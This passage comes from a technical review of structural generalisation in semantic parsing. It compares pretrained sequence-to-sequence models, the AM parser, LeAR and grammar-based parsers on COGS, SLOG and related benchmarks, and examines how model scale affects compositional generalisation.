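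T5 and BART had one advantage in this comparison, because Yao and Koller selected the best version of each model using a sample of the generalisation set, whereas the AM parser's developers selected theirs using only ordinary sentences.

The AM parser had a different advantage, because the version in the table was trained on Kim and Linzen's larger training set, which has 100 examples of each critical word. When trained on the same examples as T5, it scored only 78.3% overall, about five points below T5. Almost all of the loss was on the lexical types, where the parser typically produced a logical form of the right shape but put a related word in it, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog". It averaged 76.5% on these types, compared with T5's 96.9%, but still averaged 89.6% on the structural types. The larger training set doesn't help BART with structure. In the earlier version of the study, BART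 trained on that set scored 0.0%, 0.2% and 10.2% on the three structural types.

### Which parsers use pretraining

The best AM parser is partly pretrained, because it uses word vectors from BERT. Weißenhorn and colleagues also trained a version that learned its word vectors from COGS alone. The two parsers, together with T5 and the well-tuned Transformer from *The Devil is in the Detail*, come close to the four-model experiment described at the start, since all four learned from the same 24,155 examples.

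| Mean accuracy on the three structural types (%) | No pretraining | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 0 (Transformer) | 2.9 (T5-base) |
| AM parser | 74.6 | 89.6 |

Built-in structure makes a difference of 75 to 87 points on COGS, compared with 3 to 15 for pretraining. Model size can't explain the AM parser's lead, since the parser has about 11 million trainable weights and T5-base has 220 million. But the comparison isn't perfectly matched, because T5 and BERT were pretrained differently and the two models without pretraining differ in more than their use of trees.

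The 15 points that BERT adds to the AM parser come entirely from the object-to-subject type, where accuracy rose from 26.1% to 71.5%. The standard deviations between runs were 15 and 24 points, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. BERT made no real difference to either kind of nesting. LeAR, which Weißenhorn and colleagues do not list among the models that use pretraining, scored 92.5% on the object-to-subject type. A parser can therefore generalise to this structure without pretraining, even though the AM parser seems to benefit from pretraining.

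On the lexical types, BERT raised the AM parser's average from 60.7% to 76.5%. Both versions scored well below T5 and the tuned Transformer, which reached 95% without pretraining. The AM parser's rules determine how meanings combine, but they don't help it learn a word from a single example.

### The same failure with simpler outputs

T5 might fail on COGS because of the particular logical forms it has to write. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue that incidental details of these forms, such as the numbering of variables, cause much of the difficulty. Yao and Koller had already tried replacing the logical forms altogether.

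They made three new datasets from the COGS sentences. In Syntax-COGS, the model writes the sentence's syntax tree in brackets. In POS-COGS, it writes only the part of speech of each word, such as "Det N V" for "The baby screamed". In QA-COGS-base, it gets questions that it can answer by copying part of the sentence. For example, after "The cake on the table burned", the question is "What was burned?" and the answer is "the cake on the table".

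| T5-base, accuracy by output (%) | Phrases moved from object to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 96.9 |
| Syntax tree | 4.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 99.4 |
| Parts of speech | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 98.1 |
| Copied answer | 100.0 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 100.0 |

T5 did almost as badly at producing syntax trees and parts of speech, which contain no variables, as at producing logical forms. Numbering variables therefore can't be the whole explanation for its failure. By contrast, the Neural Berkeley Parser, whose decoder can only build trees, scored 84%, 95% and 98% on the structural types of Syntax-COGS.

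T5 makes similar errors on "The baby on a tray in the house screamed" in all three formats. The correct tags are Det N P Det N P Det N V. T5 wrote Det N V Det N P Det N P Det N, which has two tags too many and puts a verb straight after the first noun. In the syntax tree, it labelled "on" as a verb. In the logical form, it made the tray the object of "scream", which takes no object. Each time, T5 fitted the sentence to the pattern in its training data, with a subject, then a verb, then an object with phrases attached.

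On POS-COGS, the "structure-aware" system that Yao and Koller used for comparison gives each word its most frequent tag from the training set. It contains no grammar and no trees, yet it scored 92%, 98% and 100% on the structural types. Its only built-in knowledge is that each word gets exactly one tag, which is enough to prevent the errors T5 made. A fixed correspondence between input words and output symbols is therefore sufficient for this task, so the gap isn't evidence of a need for linguistic structure in any strong sense. The AM parser and the Berkeley parser both have something similar to this correspondence in addition to their trees.

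### Encoder or decoder?

BART and T5 were pretrained on vast amounts of English, and earlier research had found a good deal of grammatical information in similar networks. Yao and Koller tested whether BART's encoder loses that information on COGS sentences or its decoder fails to use it.

They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular kind of information from a network's internal vectors, and kept the encoder's pretrained weights fixed. One probe had to label every phrase in a sentence, and the other had to identify every relation, such as "the baby is the agent of screamed". They trained each probe once on the original COGS training set and once with 60% of the generalisation set added. The table shows the share of sentences that the phrase-labelling probe got completely right.

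| Phrase-labelling probe (%) | Phrases moved from object to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART vectors, new structures in training | 85 | 80 | 83 |
| Random vectors, new structures in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BART vectors, original training set | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The random vectors are a control to check that the probe isn't learning the answers by itself. It clearly wasn't doing so on phrase labelling. The evidence is less clear for relations, because that probe reached 65% on nested prepositional phrases even with random vectors, compared with 92% with BART's.

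Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures the necessary information but the decoder cannot use it to generalise. The last row of the table makes this less certain. A probe has no decoder like BART's, but when trained on the original data it failed on the same structures. The encoder may represent a phrase attached to a subject differently from the same phrase attached to an object. A classifier could then learn to read either representation from examples, but be unable to apply what it learned from objects to subjects. This would be similar to the entanglement that Zheng and Lapata describe, and the encoder's vectors would be partly responsible for the failure.

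Another experiment gave BART the correct syntax tree as bracketed input during both training and testing, but this barely helped. Accuracy rose from 0.5% to 5.3% on nested clauses, fell from 11.8% to 7.7% on nested prepositional phrases, and stayed at zero on the object-to-subject type. Two other ways of supplying syntax changed the overall score by +1.0 and −6.4 points. So BART's errors don't come only from failing to work out the syntax. However, BART received the tree as a longer string of symbols, so a new structure still produced a new kind of string. BART still had to learn what the brackets mean, whereas the AM parser's operations apply to any tree.

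### Copying an answer and settling an ambiguity

T5 can evidently produce much longer outputs than it saw in training, as long as it only has to copy them, and this limits how far one can generalise from its other failures. The longest answers in the QA-COGS-base generalisation set have 57 tokens, compared with 19 in training, yet T5 correctly answered about 95% of the questions about nested clauses and 97% of those about nested prepositional phrases.

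Yao and Koller suggest that simple rules may be enough here, such as taking everything to the left of the verb as the subject. T5 had also been trained on question answering before fine-tuning, which may be why it did better than BART, which scored 59% and 69% on the two nesting types. Yao and Koller conclude that structural generalisation is hard only when the decoder's task is complex enough.

To rule out such shortcuts, they wrote a harder set of questions, QA-COGS-disamb, in which agreement between words settles an ambiguity. One half uses pairs like these:

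- "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept"
- "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and sleeps"

In the first sentence, "slept" matches "said" in tense, so Oliver slept. In the second, "sleeps" matches "discovers", so it is part of what Oliver said. The question asks what Oliver said. The other half uses singular and plural, as in "the cakes beside a plate that were cooked", where "were" shows that the cakes, not the plate, were cooked. The training set has three of the four combinations of tense or number, and the test set has the fourth.

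T5 scored 16% on the tense questions and 22% on the number questions, and BART scored 37% and 14%. All four scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two readings, so the models must often have learned a wrong rule. For example, if the missing combination is the one where "says" and "sleeps" are both in the present tense, a model could learn to connect the last verb to the first one only when both are in the past, and to the nearer verb otherwise. This rule would fit every training example and give the wrong reading for every test sentence.

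The result therefore illustrates inductive bias well, but it is weaker evidence about structure. Both ways of connecting the verb occur in training, and only the combination of tenses is new. Built-in structure also didn't solve the problem in any realistic way. A version of BART that selects its answer by marking where it starts and ends, which Yao and Koller count as structure-aware, scored 6% and 0% on the two halves. Another version scored 100% on both, but only because it was given the correct syntax tree with the question and had to choose phrases from it. Yao and Koller say this information isn't usually available at test time.

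The results on the number questions are still disappointing for pretraining. T5's pretraining data must have included many English sentences in which "was" or "were" shows which noun a clause describes, but T5 did not use that cue here.

### How T5's scores differ between studies

Published COGS scores for pretrained T5 models are close overall. T5-base scored between 82.9% and 85.9% with the original COGS words in all the studies described so far. Orhan's best model, a multilingual T5 with about 3 billion weights, reached 84.6%.

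The scores on nesting vary more. Zheng and Lapata's T5-base got 12.5% on nested clauses and 18.0% on nested prepositional phrases, while Yao and Koller's got 0.0% and 8.6%. Neither study explains the difference, and the use of generalisation-set samples for selection does not explain it either, since both teams did this. Weißenhorn and colleagues report that Orhan's larger model scored 0% and 10%, which suggests that increasing the size of this generation of models did little to improve structural generalisation.

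All three studies found 0% on the object-to-subject type. That result is much more reliable than any particular nesting score, which could vary by a few points with the training settings.

Some higher scores for T5 come from different versions of the task. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the logical forms without variables. Wu and colleagues note that models score much better in this format, but object that it doesn't preserve the meaning. For example, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes a form in which "zebra" appears twice, with nothing to show that both refer to the same zebra. T5 can also reach 100% when it is trained on extra examples generated by a grammar, as a later section describes.

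### Are the rules fitted to the benchmark?

Of the two parsers, LeAR is more vulnerable to this objection. Its designers listed the operations for COGS by hand, including separate ones for "on", "in" and "beside". They also specified that ON takes two entities and returns an entity, so "the baby on a tray" can go wherever "the baby" can, which is what the object-to-subject type tests. LeAR still has to learn when to use the operation, but not that the result is an entity.

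LeAR's lexical scores also depend on a table, built automatically from the training data, that gives each of 731 words and phrases exactly one meaning. This table all but prevents LeAR from writing "kennel" for "hedgehog", as the AM parser does. Weißenhorn and colleagues found from LeAR's code that it ignores the difference between "a" and "the" and is scored on its own internal representation. Its 98.9% is therefore not an exact-match score on the same outputs that T5 has to write.

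On the other hand, the rule that a noun with a phrase attached still behaves like a noun is true of English in general. The same design also works on CFQ's MCD splits, where LeAR scored 90.9% with just two operations for combining phrases, compared with 40.9% for T5-11B. However, LeAR's score counts any query with the right meaning as correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts must redesign the operations for each new task, and that the method is less suitable when one word combines several meanings, such as "brother", which may have to become both "sibling" and "male".

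The AM parser is harder to dismiss as a product of the benchmark, because its developers built it for large collections of ordinary English sentences annotated with meaning graphs. Weißenhorn and colleagues kept most of its settings from that work, but added one feature with COGS in mind, which gives the parser the distance between two words. In ordinary English, "the ball in the bottle on the table" can mean that either the ball or the bottle is on the table. In COGS, a phrase always belongs to the noun immediately before it. With the larger training set and BERT, the distance feature raised accuracy on nested prepositional phrases from 41.5% to 98.6%, and on the object-to-subject type from 49.1% to 77.7%.

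Distance information alone does not explain the AM parser's success. Zheng and Lapata's Transformer with relative positions also had it, and scored zero on all three structural types. The AM parser also gets essentially every nested clause right without the distance feature. Its built-in structure helps most where it allows only one answer. Weißenhorn and colleagues explain that a verb like "said" has one slot for a clause, so Apply determines where the clause belongs. Modify can attach any number of phrases to a noun, so the rules alone do not determine which noun is correct.

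The conversion to graphs gives the AM parser another advantage. Each node belongs to a particular word, so a simple program can fill in the variable numbers and put the conditions in the order COGS requires. T5 has to generate the numbers and the order itself. This difference probably exaggerates the gap on logical forms, but it cannot explain why T5 also fails on Syntax-COGS.

It may be possible to generalise with less built-in structure than either parser has. Petit, Corro and Yvon (2023), in *Structural generalization in COGS*, describe a parser that labels each word without first building a tree. The label, called a supertag, lists the roles the word needs others to fill and the roles it fills itself. For example, "screamed" needs an agent, and "baby" fills that role. The parser chooses the best labels for the whole sentence, requiring the number of agents needed to equal the number supplied,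 and likewise for every other role. It then matches the words that need a role filled with the words that fill it.

The allowed labels include every combination of needs and offers that occur separately in training. If the training data has some nouns with a phrase attached and others that are agents, the parser can also label a noun as an agent with a phrase attached, even if that combination never appeared in training. Petit and colleagues report significantly better results on the structural types, and conclude that local choices with a consistency check on the whole sentence are enough. But the rule for combining labels is itself built-in structure, and it supplies much of what the object-to-subject type requires.

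Claims for built-in structure vary in strength. Weißenhorn and colleagues stated in the title of the earlier version of their study that compositional generalisation requires compositional parsers, but in the published version they only conjecture that building in compositionality is beneficial. Donatelli and Koller, in a review of research on compositionality, go further, arguing that a parser can both handle a wide range of language and learn the right generalisations from limited data only if its design is based on the principle of compositionality.

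A slightly modified version of BART set a new record on a large collection of ordinary English sentences, so it can evidently learn complex structures when its training data contain enough of them. Weißenhorn and colleagues suggest that BART may depend on a variety of structures that COGS lacks. The evidence for the parsers is also narrow, because COGS tests only three types of structural generalisation. Only one of these doesn't involve deeper nesting, and the AM parser's score on it fell to 26% without BERT when it trained on the same examples as T5. SLOG tests seventeen types, so it is a broader test of whether the parsers' advantage holds.

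## Seventeen kinds of new sentence structure in the SLOG benchmark

COGS has only three structural types, so a parser can look nearly perfect after solving very few problems. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) expanded the test to 17 structural types and left out the lexical ones. The AM parser, which had averaged about 90% on the structural types in COGS, scored 70.8% on SLOG, and none of the Transformers tested scored above 41%. In 2026, a parser with hand-written grammar rules and a stronger pretrained network reached 90.7%.

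### Four groups of new structures

SLOG keeps the format of COGS, with 1,000 test sentences of each type.

| Group | Types | In the training set | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 6 | Sentences with one, two or four levels of nesting | "Ava said that Emma liked that Max believed that the cat slept" |
| Modifiers in new positions | 4 | Modifiers on direct objects, as in "Noah saw the cat that froze" | "The cat that froze smiled" |
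| New gap positions | 2 | Questions and relative clauses about subjects and direct objects | "Who did Noah give the cake to?" |
| New wh-questions | 5 | Simple questions, plus statements with nested clauses | "What did Emma say that the cat found?" |

A gap is the empty place where a word would stand in an ordinary statement. In "What did Emma see?", the gap is after "see", because "what", which refers to the thing seen, comes at the start of the sentence. The training set has gaps for subjects and direct objects, and the test adds gaps for indirect objects, both in questions and in relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to".

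In COGS, the test sentences with unfamiliar nesting are always deeper than those in training and often longer, so a model may fail on them because of their depth or their length. SLOG's new nesting types help separate these causes. Its training set has sentences with up to two levels of nesting and with four, and its test set has sentences with three levels and with five to twelve. Length alone can't explain a model's failure at three levels, because the model has trained on sentences with four. SLOG also adds centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as in "Eva saw the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". The reader has to keep track of the cat while finding out what the dog did.

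For the modifier types, Li and colleagues added 200 phrases that stand on their own, such as "the cat on the table". Wu and colleagues had pointed out that the COGS training data might suggest that such phrases belong only in the object. The added phrases hint that this isn't so, but no training sentence has one as its subject. (A later section covers the more varied versions of SLOG that Moisio and colleagues have since made.)

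The complete training set has 32,755 examples, which is 8,600 more than the standard COGS training set.

### Nesting is easy for the AM parser and hard for Transformers

Li and colleagues tested four models. One was a small Transformer with no pretraining, using the well-tuned settings from *The Devil is in the Detail*. The others were T5-base, the AM parser with BERT, and LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model that Meta released in 2023. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA by training only a small number of added weights.

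They also changed the scoring, because exact match counts a logical form as wrong if it lists the right conditions in a different order or numbers the variables differently, even though the meaning is the same. Sorting the conditions and renumbering the variables before the comparison raised T5's score from 23.4% to 40.6% and LLaMA's from 27.6% to 40.1%. The unpretrained Transformer gained only three points. The AM parser gained none, since it builds a graph and a program then writes out the logical form. The table uses the new scoring and gives each type equal weight within its group.

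| Mean accuracy (%) | Transformer, no pretraining | T5-base | LLaMA-7B | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 28.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 99.9 |
| Modifiers in new positions | 19.3 | 22.9 | 46.2 | 69.6 |
| New gap positions | 23.6 | 0.2 | 38.0 | 20.7 |
| New wh-questions | 33.5 | 71.7 | 28.2 | 57.0 |
| All 17 types | 27.1 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 |

About 21 points of the AM parser's 30-point lead over T5 come from the six nesting types. On the other eleven types, the parser averages 55% and T5 averages 41%.

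Length explains part of the Transformers' trouble with nesting. On sentences with five or more levels, all three scored zero whenever the correct output was longer than any in training. They also did badly when its length was within the range seen in training. In those cases, LLaMA got 46% of the nested prepositional phrases right, 40% of the nested clauses and none of the centre-embedded sentences. The unpretrained Transformer also failed on every centre-embedded sentence with three levels, although it had trained on ones with four levels.

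The results for modifiers depend on what stands between a verb and the nouns that belong to it.

| Accuracy with "on the mat" in a new position (%) | T5-base | LLaMA-7B | AM parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" | 97.5 | 98.2 | 93.6 |
| "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat" | 50.5 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish" | 9.7 | 36.3 | 77.9 |
| "A cat on a mat ate a fish" | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 |

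In the last two sentences, "mat" comes between the verb and one of its nouns, and the Transformers tend to connect the verb to whichever noun is closer. The second sentence doesn't have this problem, but models often interpret it as saying that the fish is on the mat. They seem to have learned that a prepositional phrase describes the noun right after the verb, which is true of the training sentences. The AM parser is much better at all but the first of these constructions, though it still gets over 40% of the subject sentences wrong.

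Li and colleagues acknowledge that a pretrained model's success is hard to interpret, because its pretraining text may contain the structures withheld from SLOG's training set. Very deep centre embedding is probably an exception, since it is so rare in real text. T5 and LLaMA scored 0% on it and the AM parser scored 99.5%, which is the benchmark's best evidence that built-in structure can help where pretraining did not.

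### Where the AM parser fails

The AM parser got every question like "What did Ava say that the cat saw?" wrong. The correct tree connects "what" to "saw", and this link crosses the one leading to "say". The version of the parser Li and colleagues used can only build trees without crossing links, so it could not produce the right answer. Another version allows crossing links and got 36% of these questions right, but it did worse on most other types. LeAR's phrase-structure trees also rule out crossing links, so Li and colleagues expect it to have similar difficulties.

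The parser also scored zero on relative clauses like "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", though here the rules are not obviously the cause. The neural network can only give words graph pieces that occurred in training, and if the right piece was rare, it tends to choose a more common one. Given "What did Emma sell to Liam?", it made "what" the seller and Emma the thing sold. On questions about direct and indirect objects, accuracy ranged from 0% to about 80% depending on the random seed.

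T5 made a comparable mistake in about 95% of questions about an indirect object. It treated "who" as the thing given rather than the recipient, because the training questions about objects had only that pattern. The parser's algebra therefore guarantees a correct meaning only if the neural part's predictions are right, and those predictions follow frequent patterns much as T5's do. This weakens the claim that a compositional architecture solves structural generalisation. The AM parser solves nesting, where the same few pieces recur, but it does worse than T5 on wh-questions as a group.

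### The output format can erase the parser's lead

Li and colleagues also ran the three Transformers with Qiu and colleagues' shorter logical forms, which have no variables. "A cat slept" becomes `sleep(agent=cat)`. T5's score rose from 40.6% to 72.7% and LLaMA's from 40.1% to 71.3%, slightly above the AM parser's 70.8% on the original forms. The unpretrained Transformer's score hardly changed, at 28.7%. Herzig and colleagues had likewise found on CFQ that a more convenient format helped mainly the pretrained model.

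In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024), T5-base scored 77.6% with these shorter forms, and 79.3% after extra training on syntax. The paper's scoring ignores the order of a verb's roles, and the paper used about a tenth of the generalisation data to choose its settings, so the 77.6% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 72.7% either.

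Li and colleagues advise against comparing scores across the two formats because Wu and colleagues had found the short one ambiguous. But they also note that SLOG never repeats a noun within a sentence, so a program can recover the full form from each short one. The AM parser also relies on a conversion program. Much of the parser's overall lead probably came from not having to write variables, although T5 still scored only 7.8% on deep centre embedding in the short format.

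### Learning to combine words with a cellular automaton

Two systems from 2026 split the task differently between learned and built-in parts. The first, from *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, April 2026), gives each word a type from combinatory categorial grammar. The type specifies what the word must combine with and on which side. An intransitive verb has the type S\NP, meaning that it forms a sentence (S) with a noun phrase (NP) on its left. A transitive verb has the type (S\NP)/NP, so it must first combine with a noun phrase on its right.

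The system works in four steps:

1. BERT, with its pretrained weights frozen, turns the words into vectors. The system then drops articles and other function words.
2. A small network replaces each vector with one of 32 codes, which removes most of what BERT knows about the rest of the sentence.
3. A neural cellular automaton updates every word's state repeatedly, looking only at that word and its immediate neighbours. It applies the same learned rule at every position, for up to 60 steps.
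4. A final layer reads a grammatical type from each state.

The automaton has to learn how neighbouring pieces merge, and the whole system has only 81,000 trainable weights. But the title understates how much is built in. Wei specified 24 types by hand and used hand-written merge rules to produce the parses that the network learns from. The system also needs the same kind of rules to turn the predicted types into a meaning.

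Overall accuracy was 67.3%, close to the AM parser's. It was at or near 100% on eleven sentence types, including all six nesting types, and at or near zero on five. One of the five covers sentences like "The cake on the table burned", a type on which T5 had also scored zero in COGS. The automaton learned to attach a phrase to an object and to build a sentence from a subject and a verb, but it could not attach such a phrase to a subject. Directed types were evidently not enough for this generalisation when the system had to learn the combining rule from examples.

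Li and colleagues added wh-questions and relative clauses to the COGS data to make SLOG's training set. Wei mistakenly says that the training data contain neither structure and match the COGS training set exactly, and attributes most of the failures on wh-questions to their absence from training. The training-set size Wei gives, 32,755, is that of SLOG, not standard COGS. Wei therefore seems to have trained on the right data but misdescribed it, so the scores remain comparable.

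Wei divided the questions with modified nouns into ten patterns. The system was right on all 414 questions that asked about a subject or used a passive verb, and wrong on all 586 that asked about the object of an active verb. Wei attributes the failures to the network never having seen a verb whose object had moved to the front. That explanation needs revising, because the training set has many such questions, including "What did Emma see?". It may still apply to verbs such as "give", which don't appear in the training questions.

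### Hand-written rules that distinguish left from right

Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, published in July, keeps the frozen encoder and the 32 codes but replaces the automaton with 37 hand-written merge rules. A single layer predicts one of 26 types for each word, and a standard parsing algorithm then combines neighbouring pieces. Only 30,000 weights are trainable. "The dog chased the cat beside a car" takes four steps:

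1. "Beside" and "car" form a modifier.
2. The modifier attaches to "cat" on its left, which records that the cat is beside the car.
3. "Chased" takes "cat" on its right as the one chased.
4. The result takes "dog" on its left as the one who chases.

Each rule applies to two pieces in a fixed order, so a noun's role depends on which side it is on. The AM parser's two operations, Apply and Modify, don't take word order into account, so the neural network has to make such distinctions.

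Wei's scores compare relations between words, regardless of order or numbering. This is close to the scoring that Li and colleagues used, although it doesn't check the difference between "the" and "a". The table below sorts the types into Li and colleagues' groups. (Wei counts questions about indirect objects as wh-questions instead of new gap positions.)

| Mean accuracy (%) | AM parser, BERT | Automaton, BERT | Directed rules, BERT | Directed rules, DeBERTa |
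|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 99.9 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 90.5 |
| Modifiers in new positions | 69.6 | 51.2 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| New gap positions | 20.7 | 50.0 | 84.2 | 98.8 |
| New wh-questions | 57.0 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 92.0 |
| All 17 types | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

The two middle columns are the most useful for judging built-in structure, because both systems use frozen BERT and nearly the same types. Replacing learned combination with written rules raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from 0% to 92.8%, and on direct-object questions with verbs like "give" from 0% to 96.3%. The systems differ in other ways, but such large gains on the sentences the automaton could not handle suggest that the rules supplied what it had not learned.

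The rules did not help everywhere. On nested clauses, the automaton scored 100%, while the rule-based parser with BERT averaged less than 20%, though individual runs ranged from 0% to 99.6%. As with the AM parser, the rules can only use the types that the neural network outputs.

Wei attributes the improvement over the AM parser to direction. With BERT, the new parser does better on all five kinds of structure where a modifier or gap changes position, by an average of 30 points, and worse on all six nesting kinds. This pattern gives some support to the explanation, but one kind accounts for most of the gain. On relative clauses about an indirect object, the new parser scored 96.9% and the AM parser zero, and without them the average gain is 13 points. Wei had also added a special type for that construction. Li and colleagues' analysis suggests another reason for the AM parser's zero, which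 is that the graph pieces it needed were rare in training. The new parser's overall five-point lead with BERT is smaller than the variation between its runs.

### What the best score depends on

Wei's 90.7% is the highest SLOG score reported so far. The system combines a grammar written for this benchmark with DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer and larger pretrained encoder than BERT. Built-in structure can therefore handle most of SLOG, but the score also depends on the encoder. Wei tried nine pretrained encoders with the same grammar, and the results ranged from 69.8% to 90.7%. The other eight all scored below 80%, and some large encoders did worse than their smaller versions, so it isn't clear why DeBERTa-v3-large did so well. The 90.7% is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best of nine test scores.

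Even this parser correctly parsed only 52% of sentences with a relative clause in the subject, slightly less than the AM parser. Its overall lead of 20 points over the AM parser reflects both different rules and a different encoder, because Wei could not run the AM parser with DeBERTa. Nobody has tested the directed rules without a pretrained encoder, so results on SLOG are still missing for one of the four models needed to separate the contributions of pretraining and grammar.

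LLaMA-7B appears to be the largest language model with a published SLOG score. No results seem to exist for any GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so it is unknown whether a current frontier model could match 90.7% without hand-written rules.

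## Whether larger models close the gap

LLaMA-7B has about thirty times as many weights as T5-base, yet the two models scored almost the same on SLOG. They differ in too many other ways for this to show much about the effect of size. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic comparison of model sizes in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, using models with up to 540 billion weights. Among fine-tuned models, larger ones rarely handled new combinations better than smaller ones. Size helped much more when the pretrained weights stayed fixed, although those models usually started from far lower scores.

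### Three ways to adapt a model

The study used five sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion weights, and three sizes of PaLM, a language model that Google introduced in 2022, with 8, 62 and 540 billion. Write θ for a model's weights, *x* for a question and *y* for the correct output. The three methods differ in what the model receives along with the question:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } p_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad \text{prompt tuning: } p_\theta(y \mid P, x) \qquad \text{in-context learning: } p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

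Fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, θ, while in-context learning leaves θ unchanged and uses *k* solved examples in the prompt. Prompt tuning also leaves θ unchanged, but it adjusts *P*, a sequence of 100 vectors that precedes every question.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned every T5 model and the two smaller PaLM models. They used prompt tuning only with T5 and in-context learning only with PaLM. In-context learning also had much less data. A prompt had room for about 54 of the 24,000 training examples in COGS, or 12 to 15 of the 96,000 in CFQ. For each test question, a search program picked the training examples that most resembled it.

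The tests were COGS, CFQ, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS, the calendar requests on which Zheng and Lapata had tried R-Dangle. Most of the roughly 21,000 training requests in SMCalFlow-CS involve either scheduling events or looking up who works with whom. Only 8, 16 or 32 of them combine the two skills, as in "create an event with my manager", but every request in the cross-domain test does.

### Accuracy at each size

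The table shows exact-match accuracy. The figures for CFQ, GeoQuery TMCD and SMCalFlow-CS are each averages over three splits, and the COGS figures use the shorter logical forms without variables.

| Accuracy (%) | COGS | CFQ, MCD | GeoQuery, TMCD | GeoQuery, length | SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | | |
| T5-small | 88.7 | 27.8 | 68.3 | 40.3 | 37.4 |
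| T5-base | 90.5 | 31.8 | 69.2 | 40.0 | 41.4 |
| T5-large | 90.5 | 38.7 | 71.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| T5-3B | 89.6 | 39.4 | 67.0 | 39.4 | 36.8 |
| T5-11B | 89.8 | 36.7 | 67.6 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| PaLM-8B | 90.6 | 34.0 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| PaLM-62B | 93.6 | 53.4 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 37.6 |
| *Prompt tuning* | | | | | |
| T5-small | 66.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| T5-base | 87.5 | 0.7 | 59.6 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
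| T5-large | 90.0 | 9.7 | 64.8 | 33.6 | 0.0 |
| T5-3B | 90.5 | 26.4 | 62.3 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| T5-11B | 89.5 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 41.5 | 11.2 |
| *In-context learning* | | | | | |
| PaLM-8B | 32.1 | 1.0 | 42.5 | 28.8 | 1.2 |
| PaLM-62B | 44.8 | 4.3 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 3.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 58.8 | 8.4 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 7.1 |

After fine-tuning, T5-11B did slightly worse than T5-small on three of the five tests, despite having more than 180 times as many weights. The exception is CFQ, where T5's accuracy rose by about 12 points up to 3 billion weights and then slipped, while PaLM's rose by 19 points between 8 and 62 billion. Even on CFQ, other differences between models can matter more than size, since Fu and Liu's Llama-3.1-8B did far better than PaLM-62B with about an eighth as many weights.

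In-context learning improved with model size on all five tests, but PaLM-540B still scored below fine-tuned T5-small on four of them. On the fifth, GeoQuery's length split, PaLM-540B scored at least 13 points higher than every fine-tuned model.

Much of the shortfall has little to do with new combinations. PaLM-540B got 77% of ordinary COGS sentences right, while every fine-tuned model got 100%. On a random split of CFQ it scored 55%, compared with over 99% for fine-tuning. COGS uses a different notation for each of "a boy", "the boy" and "James", and confusing them lowered in-context learning's score by 29 points, even when the prompt had many examples of each.

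The choice of examples in the prompt also mattered. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", the most similar training request might be "Schedule a meeting with Alex", but "Who is my manager" is more useful because its output shows how to look up a manager. When Qiu and colleagues let the search program see the correct answer while picking examples, PaLM-540B's average on the cross-domain calendar requests rose from 7.1% to 38.7%, about the same as fine-tuned T5-small. This can't be done in practice, but it shows that poor examples explain much of the low score. The prompts also asked for the whole output at once, whereas later methods break the sentence into parts first.

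Prompt tuning improved more steadily with size than fine-tuning. It was much worse in small models, but at 11 billion weights it was slightly ahead on CFQ and nearly 14 points ahead on GeoQuery's TMCD splits. Most of the GeoQuery lead appeared between 3 and 11 billion weights, as prompt tuning's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 81.2%. Each score comes from a single training run, so the exact size of that rise is uncertain.

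### Errors that larger models fix, and errors they add

Larger models were generally better at writing well-formed outputs. For "make an event with my manager", T5-small chose the right functions but left out closing brackets, while T5-11B wrote the whole output correctly. For "how long is the longest river", the two smallest T5 models wrote a query for the river itself, and the three larger ones correctly wrote a query for its length.

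But larger fine-tuned models were also more likely to repeat patterns from training. Given "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", T5-small looked up the members of the user's team and invited them. T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting" and invited nobody. Its output was well formed and resembled thousands of training outputs, most of which involve only events. On GeoQuery, larger fine-tuned models were more likely to copy a complete output from the training set, which is always wrong on these splits. Qiu and colleagues did not see these trends with prompt tuning or in-context learning.

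The copying also happens on a smaller scale. Given a question asking "what river flows through" a certain state, T5-11B produced the output for the rivers located in it. In the training outputs, the symbol for "river" is followed by the one for "located in" 51 times and by the one for "flows through" only 4 times. In 72% of T5-11B's errors on that split, the wrong three-symbol sequence was more common in training than the correct one. Shaw and colleagues had found the same tendency in T5-base, and fine-tuning a larger model did not reliably reduce it.

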